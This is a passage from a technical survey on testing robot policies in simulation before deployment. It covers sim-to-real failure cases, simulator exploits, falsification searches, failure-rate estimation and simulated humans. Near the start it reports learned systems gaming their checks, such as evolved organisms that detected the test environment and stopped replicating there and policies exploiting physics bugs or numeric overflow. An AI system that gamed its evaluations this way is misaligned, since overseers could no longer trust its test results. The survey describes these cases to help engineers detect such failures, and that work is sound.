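Checks can also lose their value once they influence training. In another case from Lehman and colleagues, a researcher tested mutated digital organisms in a separate environment and deleted those that replicated faster than their parents. The population evolved to recognize the test environment and stop replicating there. A policy trained with an overlap limit could similarly come to depend on overlaps just below it. It makes sense to reserve at least one check for the finished policy.

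Testers can also run the policy in a second physics engine. According to Abuelsamen, Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART all simplify friction in a similar way, while MuJoCo and Drake share a different error that lets sliding bodies push on each other across a small gap. An engine from the other group is therefore a better second test. A framework's name may not identify its engine, because Isaac Lab can run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo. A second simulator wouldn't necessarily have exposed the Habitat exploit, since several other navigation simulators also let robots slide. If the policy fails in the second engine, the error may be in that engine.

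Watching the highest-scoring trials takes little effort and has exposed many exploits. One researcher evolved creatures to jump and found that some scored almost ten times higher than before, but recordings showed them falling over and flipping their feet into the air. In another project, a program for braking aircraft on a carrier reached nearly perfect scores suspiciously early. It was applying a braking force so large that it overflowed the computer's number format and counted as zero.

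This method works best when an exploit produces a strange movement or an implausible score. A finger 2 mm inside a cup looks normal on video, and so does an arm that responds a few hundredths of a second too quickly. If every policy uses the same exploit, none of the scores stands out. Automatic detectors can review more trials than a person, but they also make mistakes. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, 2025) reports tests of such detectors on 15 environments, including Atari games and MuJoCo tasks. The detectors missed about 18% of the known cases of reward hacking, and about 22% of their alarms were false.

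The transferability approach tries to prevent exploits by restricting the search to behavior that the simulator models well. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) demonstrated it on a small four-legged robot whose gait depends on two numbers. When the team optimized the gait only in simulation, the best gaits covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds in the simulator and 411 mm on the robot. The team then tested 5,500 gaits both in the simulator and on the robot. The results differed over much of the range, but gaits in one region worked well in both.

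Their method finds such a region with about ten physical tests. It searches for gaits that travel far in simulation and should move the same way on the robot. Every 20 rounds, the robot tries the candidate that differs most from the others. The software compares the real path with the simulated one and uses the results to predict how well the simulator models similar gaits. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found this way covered 1.19 m in simulation and 1.09 m on the robot.

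The method gives up some performance in return, since the best possible gait covered about 1.5 m both in simulation and on the robot. The search will avoid the best real behavior if that behavior depends on something the simulator models badly, such as a slipping foot. According to *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a later study measured the gap in a similar way for a flapping robot, but the accuracy of the model still limits the results.

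Ten tests may also be far too few for a neural network, which can go wrong in many more ways than a gait with two settings. The comparison covers only the path of the robot's body, so a robot could follow the simulated path closely and still hit the ground, or a person's foot, much harder than in simulation. The physical tests also carry some risk, because the robot has to try unusual movements before anyone knows whether the simulator models them correctly.

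## Case reports of behavior that passed in simulation and failed on the robot

A policy can fail on the robot because the simulator lacks something the real task depends on, such as a joint that sticks or a leg that bends, even if the policy never exploited a bug. Researchers often discover that something is missing when a robot that did well in simulation falls over, and then have to work out what it is.

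### A laptop-closing policy with no known cause

In *DEXTERA*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained robots with multi-fingered hands in simulated copies of real workspaces, each built largely from a single photograph. In one task, a two-armed robot called OpenArm had to close a laptop. The team trained a "teacher" policy by trial and error in simulation, with access to exact object positions and contact forces. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only what the real robot can sense, such as camera images and joint positions. The student closed the laptop in 96 of 100 simulated trials but only 6 of 20 real ones. Even allowing for the small number of real trials, its true success rate on the real robot is probably below 55%.

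Wu and colleagues don't identify a cause, but their other results rule out some simple ones. They adapted human demonstrations to the real laptop's position, kept the movements that worked in simulation, and replayed them on the robot without camera feedback. This closed the laptop in all 30 attempts, so the simulated hinge and arm were accurate enough for at least one way of closing the lid, though the student may have pushed on it differently.

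The simulated images must also have been realistic enough for some policies to learn from. When trained only on simulated data, π0.5 closed the real laptop in 75% of trials, and a simpler imitation policy called ACT did so in 65%. The teacher-student method also worked on a KUKA arm with a different hand, where it closed the laptop in 82% of simulated trials and 75% of real ones. The problem therefore seems specific to how this student sensed or moved on OpenArm, and the experiments can't separate the two.

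More trials in the same simulator would not have helped. A better test would be to record the camera images and joint readings during a successful replay, feed them to the student policy, and compare its commands with those it gives in the matching simulated scene. Large differences would point to sensing as the cause. The test would not require the student to control the robot.

Adding real demonstrations to the training data raised the average real success rate of three other policies from 29.2% to 61.9% across six tasks. Wu and colleagues didn't try this with the student, so nobody knows whether it would fix the laptop failure. With the added data, ACT closed the laptop in 46% of simulated trials and 80% of real ones, so a developer who screened policies in simulation might have discarded it.

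### Motors and joints

In *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) traced their failure to a physical part. They trained a walking policy for Saturn Lite, a 32 kg six-legged robot made by Lenovo, and randomized joint inertia, joint damping, motor strength and other settings. The real robot could walk backward but fell when walking forward.

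Hu and colleagues fitted a learned motor model to recordings of the robot walking backward, then used the model to train a new policy. The robot could now walk forward on flat ground, somewhat unsteadily, but it couldn't climb stairs. They suspect this was because the recordings covered only backward walking on flat ground.

They then moved individual joints back and forth and fitted a model of inertia and friction to the motion. Static friction, which makes a joint stick, was 0.98% of the maximum torque in the lower-leg joints, compared with 0.13% in the Unitree Go1, a widely used four-legged robot. Most of the difference came from the rings that waterproof Saturn Lite's joints, since removing them reduced the friction by 70%. Even friction below 1% of the maximum torque can stop a joint short of its target, because the motor applies little torque there.

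The robot needed its seals, so the team added static friction to the simulator. When they used the measured value from the start, the simulated robot learned to stand still. They think this was because friction blocked most of the random movements that a policy learns from early in training. Varying the friction from zero to slightly above the reference value solved the problem.

| Joint model used in training | Result in a second simulator (Webots) | Result on the robot |
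|---|---|---|
| Randomized, no static friction | Best of the three | Walked backward, fell walking forward |
| Learned motor model | Behaved abnormally, then failed | Walked on flat ground, failed on stairs |
| Randomized, with static friction | Jittered and jumped, but climbed stairs | Walked steadily and climbed stairs |

Testing in the second simulator would have led the team to choose the policy that fell. A bench test of a single joint would have revealed the friction before the robot took a step, and a simulator that included it might well have shown the fall. The paper gives no trial counts for these results, so it is better evidence for the cause of the failure than for how reliably the repair works.

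Simulators can misjudge controllers for legged robots. *Why Off-the-Shelf Physics Simulators Fail in Evaluating Feedback Controller Performance* (2017), by Neunert and colleagues, examines this problem in a case study of four-legged robots, covering motor behavior, noise and delay. Tan and colleagues, in *Sim-to-Real* (2018), cite it for its analysis of possible causes, some of which calibration can fix. On their own four-legged robot, motors that were stable in simulation oscillated in reality, and ignoring delay made the simulated robot look stable under too wide a range of control settings. They fixed these problems with a better motor model and a simulated delay.

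A simple controller shows why delay matters so much. Suppose it turns a joint toward its target at a speed of K times the remaining error. Without delay, the error shrinks for any positive K. If each command takes effect d seconds late, the joint overshoots, and it swings more and more widely once

K × d > π/2

With a delay of 20 milliseconds, the joint becomes unstable if the gain K exceeds about 79 per second. A controller with K = 100 would pass in a simulator without delay, but the real joint would oscillate out of control. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, a 2025 survey of two-legged robots, notes that real motors also smooth out rapid changes in torque, which can badly disrupt the timing of a policy trained without this effect.

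Some humanoid joints are easy to model wrongly in other ways. Menlo, which develops the Asimov humanoid, describes ankles that motors drive indirectly, so software has to convert between motor angles and ankle angles. Errors in this conversion made the robot unstable or its behavior seemingly random. The toes have no motors, but they still affect balance when the foot pushes off. Menlo's remedy was to model these parts explicitly and base the simulated delays on the measured timing of the real electronics. This is a company's account of its own product, but it describes the errors specifically enough that other teams can check for them.

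### Contact, mass and parts that bend

*OPT-Mimic* (2022) trained four movements in simulation for Solo 8, a small four-legged robot. The trot, a hop on the front legs and a backflip worked on the real robot. The fourth, stepping on two legs, lasted at most 17 seconds before the robot fell. Solo 8 has point feet and can't move its legs sideways, so it can do little to correct a sideways lean. When it stood on one leg, the plastic lower leg visibly bent to the side, whereas the simulated leg was rigid.

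The bending leg is a plausible explanation, but the movement also depended on an accurate value for the inertia of the upper body. Testing the robot with a stiffer leg would show which mattered more. Engineers could also hang a weight from the real leg, measure how far it bends, add a spring of that stiffness to the simulated leg, and see whether the simulated robot falls too.

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-world Impacts*, from the University of Pennsylvania's DAIR Lab, compared simulators with recordings of a tossed cube and of Cassie, a two-legged robot whose legs bend as it lands from a jump. The simulators reproduced nearly rigid impacts well but struggled with elastic ones. Any sufficiently stiff contact settings worked about equally well for the cube, but Cassie's landing was accurate only with the correct stiffness and damping, so validating a simulator on the cube would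 have given little evidence that it could reproduce the landing.

In another case, the problem was already visible in simulation. *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024) studied four-legged robots with a leg joint locked in place. An ordinary walking policy stayed upright in some simulated trials, but videos showed the locked leg often touching the ground and sliding quickly across it. The researchers judged this gait impractical on a real robot and trained a policy that keeps the locked leg off the ground most of the time. The survival rate alone didn't reveal the problem, but the leg's total time on the ground did. Wrong masses are harder to detect this way. The plastic bin in Hickok's digital twin was too heavy, but it would not have looked odd in the simulated trials.

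### Narrow passes and more detailed simulators

A developer can sometimes predict a failure without knowing its cause. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) tested a hand-designed walking controller on a Unitree quadruped. The robot had to reach a commanded speed without overshooting much, then stay close to it. The researchers scored performance as a margin, positive for a pass and negative for a failure, and looked for the worst margin over commands from 0.2 m/s backward to 0.3 m/s forward.

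In simulation, the worst margin was 0.014, a narrow pass. The researchers had also put a bound of 0.105 on the gap between simulation and hardware. The real margin could therefore be as low as

0.014 − 0.105 = −0.091

On the robot it was −0.045, because the robot didn't settle close enough to the commanded speed when walking forward at full speed. The calculation showed that the simulated pass was too narrow to rely on, but because it gives only a lower limit, it didn't prove that the robot would fail. That is enough information for a tester to decide to run physical trials, but fixing the controller still requires a diagnosis.

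A more detailed simulator is another option, and using one can change many pass/fail results. *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?* (2026) tested 16 navigation programs that a language model had written for a four-legged robot, half of them with a research paper as background. Each program ran in a kinematic simulator, which computes motion but not forces, and in Isaac Sim with full physics. A program passed if it completed all four trips.

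| Programs written | Passed in kinematic simulator | Passed with physics |
|---|---|---|
| Without the paper | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| With the paper | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Six programs passed in one simulator and failed in the other, and the comparison between the two groups reversed. Four passed only in the simpler simulator, as expected if physics makes the task harder, but the other two passed only with physics. Each program ran only once with physics, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The study also included no trials on a real robot to show which simulator was right.

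### Sensing and unforeseen surroundings

Sensor errors can build up during a run in ways that a short or idealized simulation misses. Menlo's *Noise is all you need to bridge the Sim-to-Real locomotion gap* attributes some failures to late messages, missed deadlines, and motion-sensor estimates that drifted just enough to upset the robot's balance. Engineers could include drift in a simulated test once they have measured it on the real sensor.

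Surroundings that nobody has thought of are harder to simulate. *Testing the Field Capabilities of the Unitree Go-1* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2024) describes a field trial of the robot at a biological field station in the Rocky Mountains. The robot handled surprisingly rugged terrain, but its legs got tangled in the stems of shrubs and other plants, and it slipped even on flat ground. After a failure, someone often had to free it by hand and restart it. The trial did not compare the robot's behavior with a simulation, so it isn't evidence that a simulated test had passed. But a developer who simulates only bare slopes and steps would not discover that the legs can get tangled.

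Burro, which makes robots that carry and tow loads on farms, gives a similar account. In *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (The Robot Report, 2026), co-founder Vibhor Sood wrote that a successful demonstration in 2018 had misled the company. In the field, the robots had to cope with rain, flat light, unreliable GPS under trees, and workers who approached from unexpected angles. Sood argues that simulation alone can't solve such problems, however sophisticated it becomes. *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), which draws on eight years of deployment, adds sensor interference and changing greenhouses.

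These accounts suggest conditions to test, but they are weak evidence about simulation. The 2018 event was a physical demonstration, so its success shows the limits of a controlled trial more than those of a simulator. The Robot Report article includes no failure counts. Burro also has a commercial reason to stress field experience, since Sood describes the company's records as "a dataset that nobody else has".

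Burro's marketing is more positive about simulation. In June 2026, Burro (2026) announced that it had developed and validated the software of a new robot, Grande 44, in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, using more than a million hours of field data. In the announcement, Sood calls the robot ready for the toughest jobs "on day one". The two positions are compatible if the simulator mainly reproduces conditions that earlier robots met in the field. It would then be a good test for known problems, but only deployment can show whether the new robot is ready for problems that earlier robots didn't meet.

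### Damage and injuries

Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a failed transfer can endanger the robot, its surroundings and the people nearby. Research papers report damage, such as two broken links on the robot arm that Fey and colleagues used for throwing. Researchers also prepare for failures, as Hu and colleagues did when they tethered their robot because it kept falling. A robot working among people has no tether, and the same fall could injure someone.

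If reliance on simulation did contribute to an injury, the public record might not show it. An accident report can describe the event, such as a robot moving while someone was within reach, without covering how the developer had tested the policy months earlier. To establish the link, an investigator would need to know which version of the policy was running, whether anyone had simulated a similar situation, and whether the developer had relied on the result instead of a physical test. The developer holds most of these records and has legal and commercial reasons not to publish them. Several other safeguards usually have to fail before a robot hurts someone, so investigators may reasonably name a missing guard or a faulty stop function as the cause, even if simulation results had also made the developer overconfident.

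### Why case reports can't give a failure rate

One well-documented case proves that a kind of failure exists. It can also establish the mechanism if the repair changes only one thing. Hu and colleagues come close to this because they compared training with and without static friction and measured the friction directly. The diagnosis for Solo 8 is less certain because it is based mainly on watching the leg bend.

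Published cases don't show how common each kind of failure is, because researchers are more likely to write up failures they can explain and fix. Suppose 90 teams fail because of poor lighting and 10 because of joint friction. If 1% of the lighting failures and half of the friction failures lead to papers, there will be about one published lighting case and five friction cases. A reader would conclude that friction is the bigger problem, although lighting caused nine times as many failures. The many cases involving legged robots may partly reflect this, since a fall is obvious and a stiff joint is easy to measure.

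Published successes are no more representative. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the robot company Figure said its simulation-trained walking policy worked on the real robot "with no tweaks or changes". That shows such transfer is possible, but not how many earlier policies failed. Outsiders also know little about how companies test. In *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger (2022) found surprisingly little information on the testing practices of companies and laboratories that build service robots.

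Estimating a failure rate requires a record of every trial, including the uninteresting ones. In *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, O’Shei (2026) describes a plan to collect such records. RoboColosseum, a project partnered with the AI company Hugging Face, intends to offer 10,000 hours of testing on more than 100 physical robots in 140 environments and to publish every trial, including failures. Researchers could then run the same policies in simulation and count how often a policy that passes there fails on a real robot. The result would still depend on which policies developers submit, and they may withhold the ones they trust least.

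## Searching simulated scenarios for failures

A robot that fails in one scenario out of 10,000 will probably pass 3,000 randomly chosen tests. Testers therefore also pick scenarios deliberately. They can work through a list of conditions and measure how much of it they have covered, or let an algorithm change the scenario until the robot fails.

### Measuring coverage

The simplest measure treats each parameter of a scenario separately. A tester divides the range of box positions or light levels into a few intervals and counts how many the tests have included. Tests can include every interval and still miss a failure that needs two conditions at once, such as a dark box in dim light, so testers also count combinations.

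Testing every combination of parameter values is rarely practical. Ten parameters with five values each give 5¹⁰ scenarios, or about 9.8 million, which would take 113 days to run at one second each. Covering every pair of values from different parameters takes far fewer scenarios. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 combinations each, or 1,125 pairs of values, and each scenario covers 45 of them. That requires at least 25 scenarios, and a few dozen are enough if a program chooses them well.

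Such a set still misses most of the 15,000 combinations of three, because 40 scenarios can cover at most 4,800. Failures that depend on such a combination are plausible in navigation. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* that an obstacle in one place may be a hazard only if other obstacles are also in particular places.

Some benchmarks test changes only one at a time. *MANIGUARD* has 1,000 scenarios, covering 200 household tasks, each in its original form and four variants. Each variant changes either the target's appearance, its location, the wording of the instruction or the background. This makes it easy to see which change caused a failure, but a policy that fails only when both the target's location and the background change would pass.

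Situation coverage counts the kinds of situation the robot has faced, such as an object slipping during a handover or a door closing while the robot is in the doorway. Engineers usually draw up the list of situations from a hazard analysis. Code coverage is the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. It is useful for hand-written software, where an untested line may hide a bug. It is of little use for a learned policy, because a neural network typically runs the same code for every image, so one trial can reach full coverage.

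Testing every scenario on a list doesn't show whether the list is complete. Tests can cover 100% of a list of slopes and steps without including the shrubs that tangled the Unitree Go-1's legs. Hodge and colleagues likewise note that written descriptions of a robot's operating conditions may not capture every scenario.

### From a requirement to a search

Falsification is an automated search for a scenario in which the robot breaks a stated requirement. Suppose the requirement is to stay at least 0.5 m from people. A plain pass or fail gives the search no direction, because a robot that passes at 0.51 m looks the same as one that passes at 3 m. The tester therefore turns the requirement into a signed margin:

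margin = (smallest distance during the trial) − 0.5 m

The margin is positive if the robot keeps its distance and negative if it comes too close. The search then runs in a loop:

1. The simulator runs a scenario, for example with a shelf 2 m from the robot's path and a person who starts walking after 3 seconds. The robot comes within 0.9 m of the person, so the margin is 0.4 m.
2. An optimizer changes the scenario, perhaps by having the person start a second later, and the margin falls to 0.15 m.
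3. The optimizer keeps making changes that should lower the margin. When it falls below zero, the software saves the scenario as a failure.

Temporal logic extends this to requirements about order and timing. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic, and software can calculate a margin from the formula. For "always", it takes the smallest margin over the trial, and for "either A or B", the larger of the two. Suppose the robot may come within 0.5 m of a person only at speeds of up to 0.25 m/s. With distance d and speed v, the margin is

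the smallest value over time of max(d − 0.5, 0.25 − v)

One term is in meters and the other in meters per second, so the tester must choose how to scale them, and that choice affects where the optimizer searches.

*MANIGUARD* also writes its requirements in temporal logic, but its monitors return only "safe" or "violation" at each step. These verdicts are enough to score a trial, and depending on the policy, 6% to 21% of successful simulated trials included a violation. To search for violations efficiently, a tester would need to add margins, such as how far a glass has tilted.

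### Choosing the next scenario

Random sampling chooses scenarios without using the margin. If one scenario in 1,000 causes a failure, finding one takes about 1,000 trials on average. But the trials can all run in parallel, and the share that fail is an unbiased estimate of the simulated failure rate.

Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the margins measured so far. It then simulates the scenario where the model predicts a low margin or is very uncertain. This can find a failure in far fewer trials, which matters if each simulation takes minutes. However, it usually works poorly with more than a few dozen parameters.

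An evolutionary search keeps the scenarios with the lowest margins, changes them randomly, and repeats the process. It works better when there are many parameters or when margins jump suddenly, but it needs more trials. Hodge and colleagues criticize these searches for requiring extensive configuration.

Reinforcement learning can train an adversary that changes the scenario as it runs, for example by nudging an object at every step. This suits failures that require a sequence of disturbances. According to Hodge and colleagues, training the adversary takes millions of rounds and a complex reward. If the reward ignores how likely each disturbance is, the adversary may learn to drop a box directly in front of a moving robot, which gives the developer very little information.

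Hodge and colleagues instead have a language model write the scenarios. A second model criticizes them, the simulator runs each one 50 times, and the first model uses the results to write variations on the hardest scenarios or entirely new ones. In a simulated room with obstacles, this method revealed that a navigation policy didn't detect when the robot was boxed in. The robot either kept trying to escape until time ran out or shoved an obstacle aside. Hodge and colleagues haven't yet tried the scenarios on a physical robot.

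### From a search to a probability

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes testing to find failures from testing to assess reliability. Assessing reliability requires an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use.

Importance sampling can connect the two. The tester draws difficult scenarios more often than they occur in use, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. If scenario x has probability p(x) in use and the tester draws it with probability q(x), then

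estimated failure rate = (1/n) × (sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failed trials)

Suppose pallets leave a mobile robot a gap narrower than 70 cm in one run in 1,000, and the robot hits a pallet in 10% of those runs. The true collision rate is 1 in 10,000. A tester runs 1,000 simulations, half of them with narrow gaps, and sees 50 collisions, all in narrow gaps. The tester weights each collision by the true frequency of narrow gaps divided by their frequency in the simulations, 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would need about half a million trials for the same precision.

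The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the tester knows where failures occur. A single collision in a wide gap would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. Even if none of the 500 wide-gap trials ends in a collision, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate there, which is 60 times the estimate. A sampler that never selects wide gaps would miss any failures there. The estimate also applies only to the simulated robot.

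### Can simulation reproduce real bugs?

A search can only find failures that the simulator can produce. Even simple simulators seem to reproduce most known bugs in hand-written navigation software. Sotiropoulos, Waeselynck and colleagues (2017), in *Can robot navigation bugs be found in simulation?*, analyzed 33 bugs in academic software for an outdoor robot and concluded that a low-fidelity simulator could reveal most of them. Only one bug, which involved mechanical vibration, needed a more realistic simulator.

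That study examined bugs the developers already knew about. Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues later compared simulated tests of a farm robot called Oz with the manufacturer's field tests. Despite crude physics, the simulation revealed most of the software problems found in the field, including the one behind the majority of failures. According to LAAS-CNRS's *Software testing of stand-alone systems*, it also revealed a problem that the field tests had missed, and the manufacturer confirmed it. But some simulated failures would not have happened in reality.

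Timperley, Afzal and colleagues (2018), in *Crashing simulated planes is cheap*, studied 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, a widely used autopilot for drones and other vehicles. They expected most to be hard to reproduce in simulation, but found the opposite:

| What it takes to trigger or observe the bug | Bugs (of 228) |
|---|---|
| Particular settings | 81 |
| Environmental conditions, such as wind | 22 |
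| Several events at the same time | 13 |
| Physical hardware | 10 |

One of the bugs made a drone spin a motor when a user disarmed it and then sent the parachute command. These two commands are enough to trigger the bug in simulation, but only if the parachute option is on. More than a third of the bugs depend on settings, so it makes sense to include settings among the parameters when measuring coverage.

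These numbers probably overstate what simulation can find. Timperley and colleagues acknowledge that simple bugs may be easier to report and fix, and so more likely to appear in the data. They also judged most of the bugs by reading the code changes, and testers would not necessarily have found every bug that simulation can reproduce. The evidence is even weaker for learned policies, because their mistakes may depend on the exact details of an image or physical contact, while a forgotten line of code causes the same mistake in any simulator.

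### A search in industrial use

*Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) applied an evolutionary search to ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot made by ANYbotics. The search starts with a simple layout, such as two boxes or a narrow corridor, and moves, resizes and rotates the obstacles to bring the robot as close to them as possible. It produced 429 tests from five layouts against one experimental navigation algorithm, A. The team then ran the same tests on a second algorithm, B, and evolved 422 new tests against B.

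| Algorithm | Tests evolved against | Success | Safety stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 40.3% | 42.2% |
| B | A | 71.2% | 7.7% |
| B | B | 68.3% | 11.1% |

A safety stop means a protective function halted the robot because it was about to hit something. With algorithm A, the robot struggled with gaps narrower than 1.5 m, where it either drove too close to an obstacle or searched for another route until time ran out.

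The first two rows aren't a fair comparison, because the search had tailored the tests to A's weaknesses. B did only slightly worse on the tests evolved against it, which suggests that it is better, but the team didn't report how A does on those. In one of the layouts with two boxes, B succeeded more often on the tests evolved against it (89.8%) than on those evolved against A (69.2%), although its safety stops rose from none to 8.3%. The search selected for shorter distances to obstacles, which did little to favor layouts in which a cautious robot gives up. Khatiri and colleagues also don't report results for randomly placed obstacles, so it is unclear how much the evolution contributed.

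ANYbotics then used the tool on its own navigation software for six months. The results are confidential, but all eight engineers surveyed rated it effective or very effective at finding unknown failures. Only three of them had used it themselves. One engineer said they had never seen a failure that the tool hadn't already produced. However, field tests of the company's current release revealed two new types of failure, and the developers had to ask for new simulated tests that targeted them. The search used stationary boxes, walls and cylinders, and engineers said it lacked sensor noise and moving objects, among other things.

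### From simulated failures to a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) took a self-driving car to a test track to find out how often simulated failures recur in reality (*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*). In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian steps into the road, hesitates and walks on. The requirement, written in temporal logic, was that the center of the car always stay more than 2.5 m from the pedestrian. The team built a digital twin of the track and used it to simulate 1,294 random combinations of the pedestrian's start time, walking distance and hesitation. About 2% broke the requirement.

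They then ran seven of these scenarios on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorized platform. Three were safe in simulation but had start times and walking distances close to those of unsafe scenarios.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, surrounded by safe scenarios | 2 | 5 | 0 |

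In one of the unsafe runs, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. In most of the others, the car's planning software kept switching between yielding and going first.

The simulation was useful for choosing tests. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half a day for about 25 runs. If 2% of random scenarios were unsafe on the track, as in simulation, the team would have needed about 50 runs to see one failure. When they tested scenarios that had failed in simulation, they saw five failures in eight runs.

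However, the simulated margin did not reliably predict which safe scenario would fail. The one that failed had a minimum distance of 5.85 m in simulation, the second largest of the seven, but 1.94 m in the unsafe run. Some of the variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand. But when the team simulated four of the track runs again using the timing measured on the track, the largest differences between the simulated and real paths were still roughly 5 to 11 meters or seconds.

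Most real failures could still come from scenarios that pass in simulation, because far more scenarios pass than fail. If 2% of scenarios fail in simulation and 62.5% of those also fail on the track, then 1.25% of all scenarios fail in both. The 98% that pass in simulation would produce more track failures than that if just 1.3% of them failed there. In the track tests, one of the 15 runs that had passed in simulation failed, though the team had picked ten of the 15 from scenarios close to failure. Fifteen runs are far too few to show that the true share is below 1.3%.

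### Searching for failures of learned policies

Policies that work from camera images can fail when the lighting or background changes, and such changes are hard to reproduce in a conventional simulator. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) look for these weaknesses without running the robot under the changed conditions. They use an image generator to edit photographs from the robot's cameras, for example to turn the table blue or add a person. They then measure how far each edited image is from the training images in the policy's internal representation, and predict a failure if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the predicted success rate on unedited images matches the policy's known rate of about 65%.

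The team ran more than 500 physical trials to check the predictions for two grasping policies under twelve changes. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between the predicted and real order of the changes were 0.8 and 0.7, respectively. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimeters cut one policy's success rate to about 10%. When the team trained that policy on about 100 extra demonstrations for each of the three changes with the worst predictions, its success under those changes rose two- to sevenfold.

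This method uses only the first image of each trial and doesn't simulate movement, so it can't detect a change in an object's weight, as Majumdar and colleagues note. It also predicts success rather than safety. A person standing near the table hardly affected that policy's success rate, but that rate doesn't measure whether the arm might hit the person.

A world model can show what the policy does next. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team edited hazards into images of a tabletop and let the policy act for eight seconds in generated video. A language model selected scenes in which the danger depends on both the image and the instruction, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles is unsafe to handle. The team reproduced examples of the unsafe behavior on the real robot, which confirms that the method can find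 real problems. Because these examples were selected, they don't show what share of the problems it finds are real.

In ordinary tests, this model predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved, so world models don't always overestimate success. But one video shows only one possible outcome. If a robot drops an open bag from high above a table, the contents may or may not spill. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for the bad outcome while keeping the robot's actions fixed. Its world model turns random noise into video, so different noise gives a different outcome. A vision-language model scores the video on whether, say, coffee beans spill. The software then adjusts the noise to raise that score, with a penalty for noise that would be unlikely to occur at random.

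With steering, the method detected 94% of failures and other serious outcomes, up from 54% without it. When Seo and colleagues used it to choose safer actions, a vision-language-action model's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. The detection rate doesn't measure false alarms, since a method that flagged every action would detect every failure. The team checked for false alarms in a simple simulated car whose true motion they knew, and the method steered toward failures only when they were possible. For a real robot, whether a failure is plausible depends on the world model, which may have learned the physics wrong.

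### What to do with the result

Like training, a search for failures can exploit simulator errors, but it favors scenarios that the simulator makes look more dangerous than they are. Any failure it finds should therefore be confirmed on hardware, with a dummy in place of a person and at low speed if possible. Repeating the simulation first helps. Fremont and colleagues got different results from identical scenarios, and suggest that results that vary little between simulations are more likely to recur on the track. A failure that doesn't recur on hardware may still be worth investigating, because it can point to an error in the simulator.

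A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret. If 10,000 random trials produce no failures, the 3/n rule bounds the simulated failure rate at 0.03%. The rule doesn't apply when an optimizer chooses the trials, because nearly all of them may be small variations of one layout. The result then doesn't bound the failure rate unless the search method has its own guarantee.

One way to guarantee safety in untested scenarios is to use a limit on how fast the margin can change. Suppose a box can stand anywhere along a wall, and moving it by 1 cm changes the margin by at most 2 cm. If the tester tries a position every 10 cm, no untested position is more than 5 cm from a tested one. A margin above 10 cm at every tested position then proves that the simulated robot is safe at all positions in between. But the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and a learned policy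 may not have such a limit. If moving the box by a millimeter makes the robot pass it on the other side, the margin can drop from half a meter to below zero.

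## Simulated workers and bystanders in safety tests

Testers can't safely ask a volunteer to reach in front of a fast-moving robot arm to see whether it stops in time, so they put a simulated person into the scene. That person's behavior matters because some hazards appear only when someone makes a mistake. A worker who follows the instructions may never come near the arm, so a test with only that worker could pass a robot cell with a gap in its guards.

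### Kinds of simulated people

| Kind of model | How the person moves | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted task steps | Follows a written list, such as walk, pick up, wait | Anything not on the list |
| Recorded motion | Repeats movements captured from real people | Reactions to the robot |
| Crowd rules | Heads for a goal and steers around others | Hands, posture, distraction |
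| Learned motion | Moves as a neural network predicts a person would | Behavior that is rare in the training data |
| Adversarial agent | Makes the movements that bring the robot closest to causing harm | How likely the behavior is |

These models of people don't include startle, habituation, fatigue or misuse unless a developer adds them. A startled worker may jerk one hand away from the arm and into something else. After months without an incident, people may stand closer and stop watching the robot. A tired worker may react late, and one in a hurry may tape over a sensor. To add any of these behaviors, a developer has to think of it first and then find data on how people do it.

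Some simulated people are much cruder. *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) used a humanoid robot on a wheeled base as the worker because its simulator had no human model.

### A virtual worker steered toward danger

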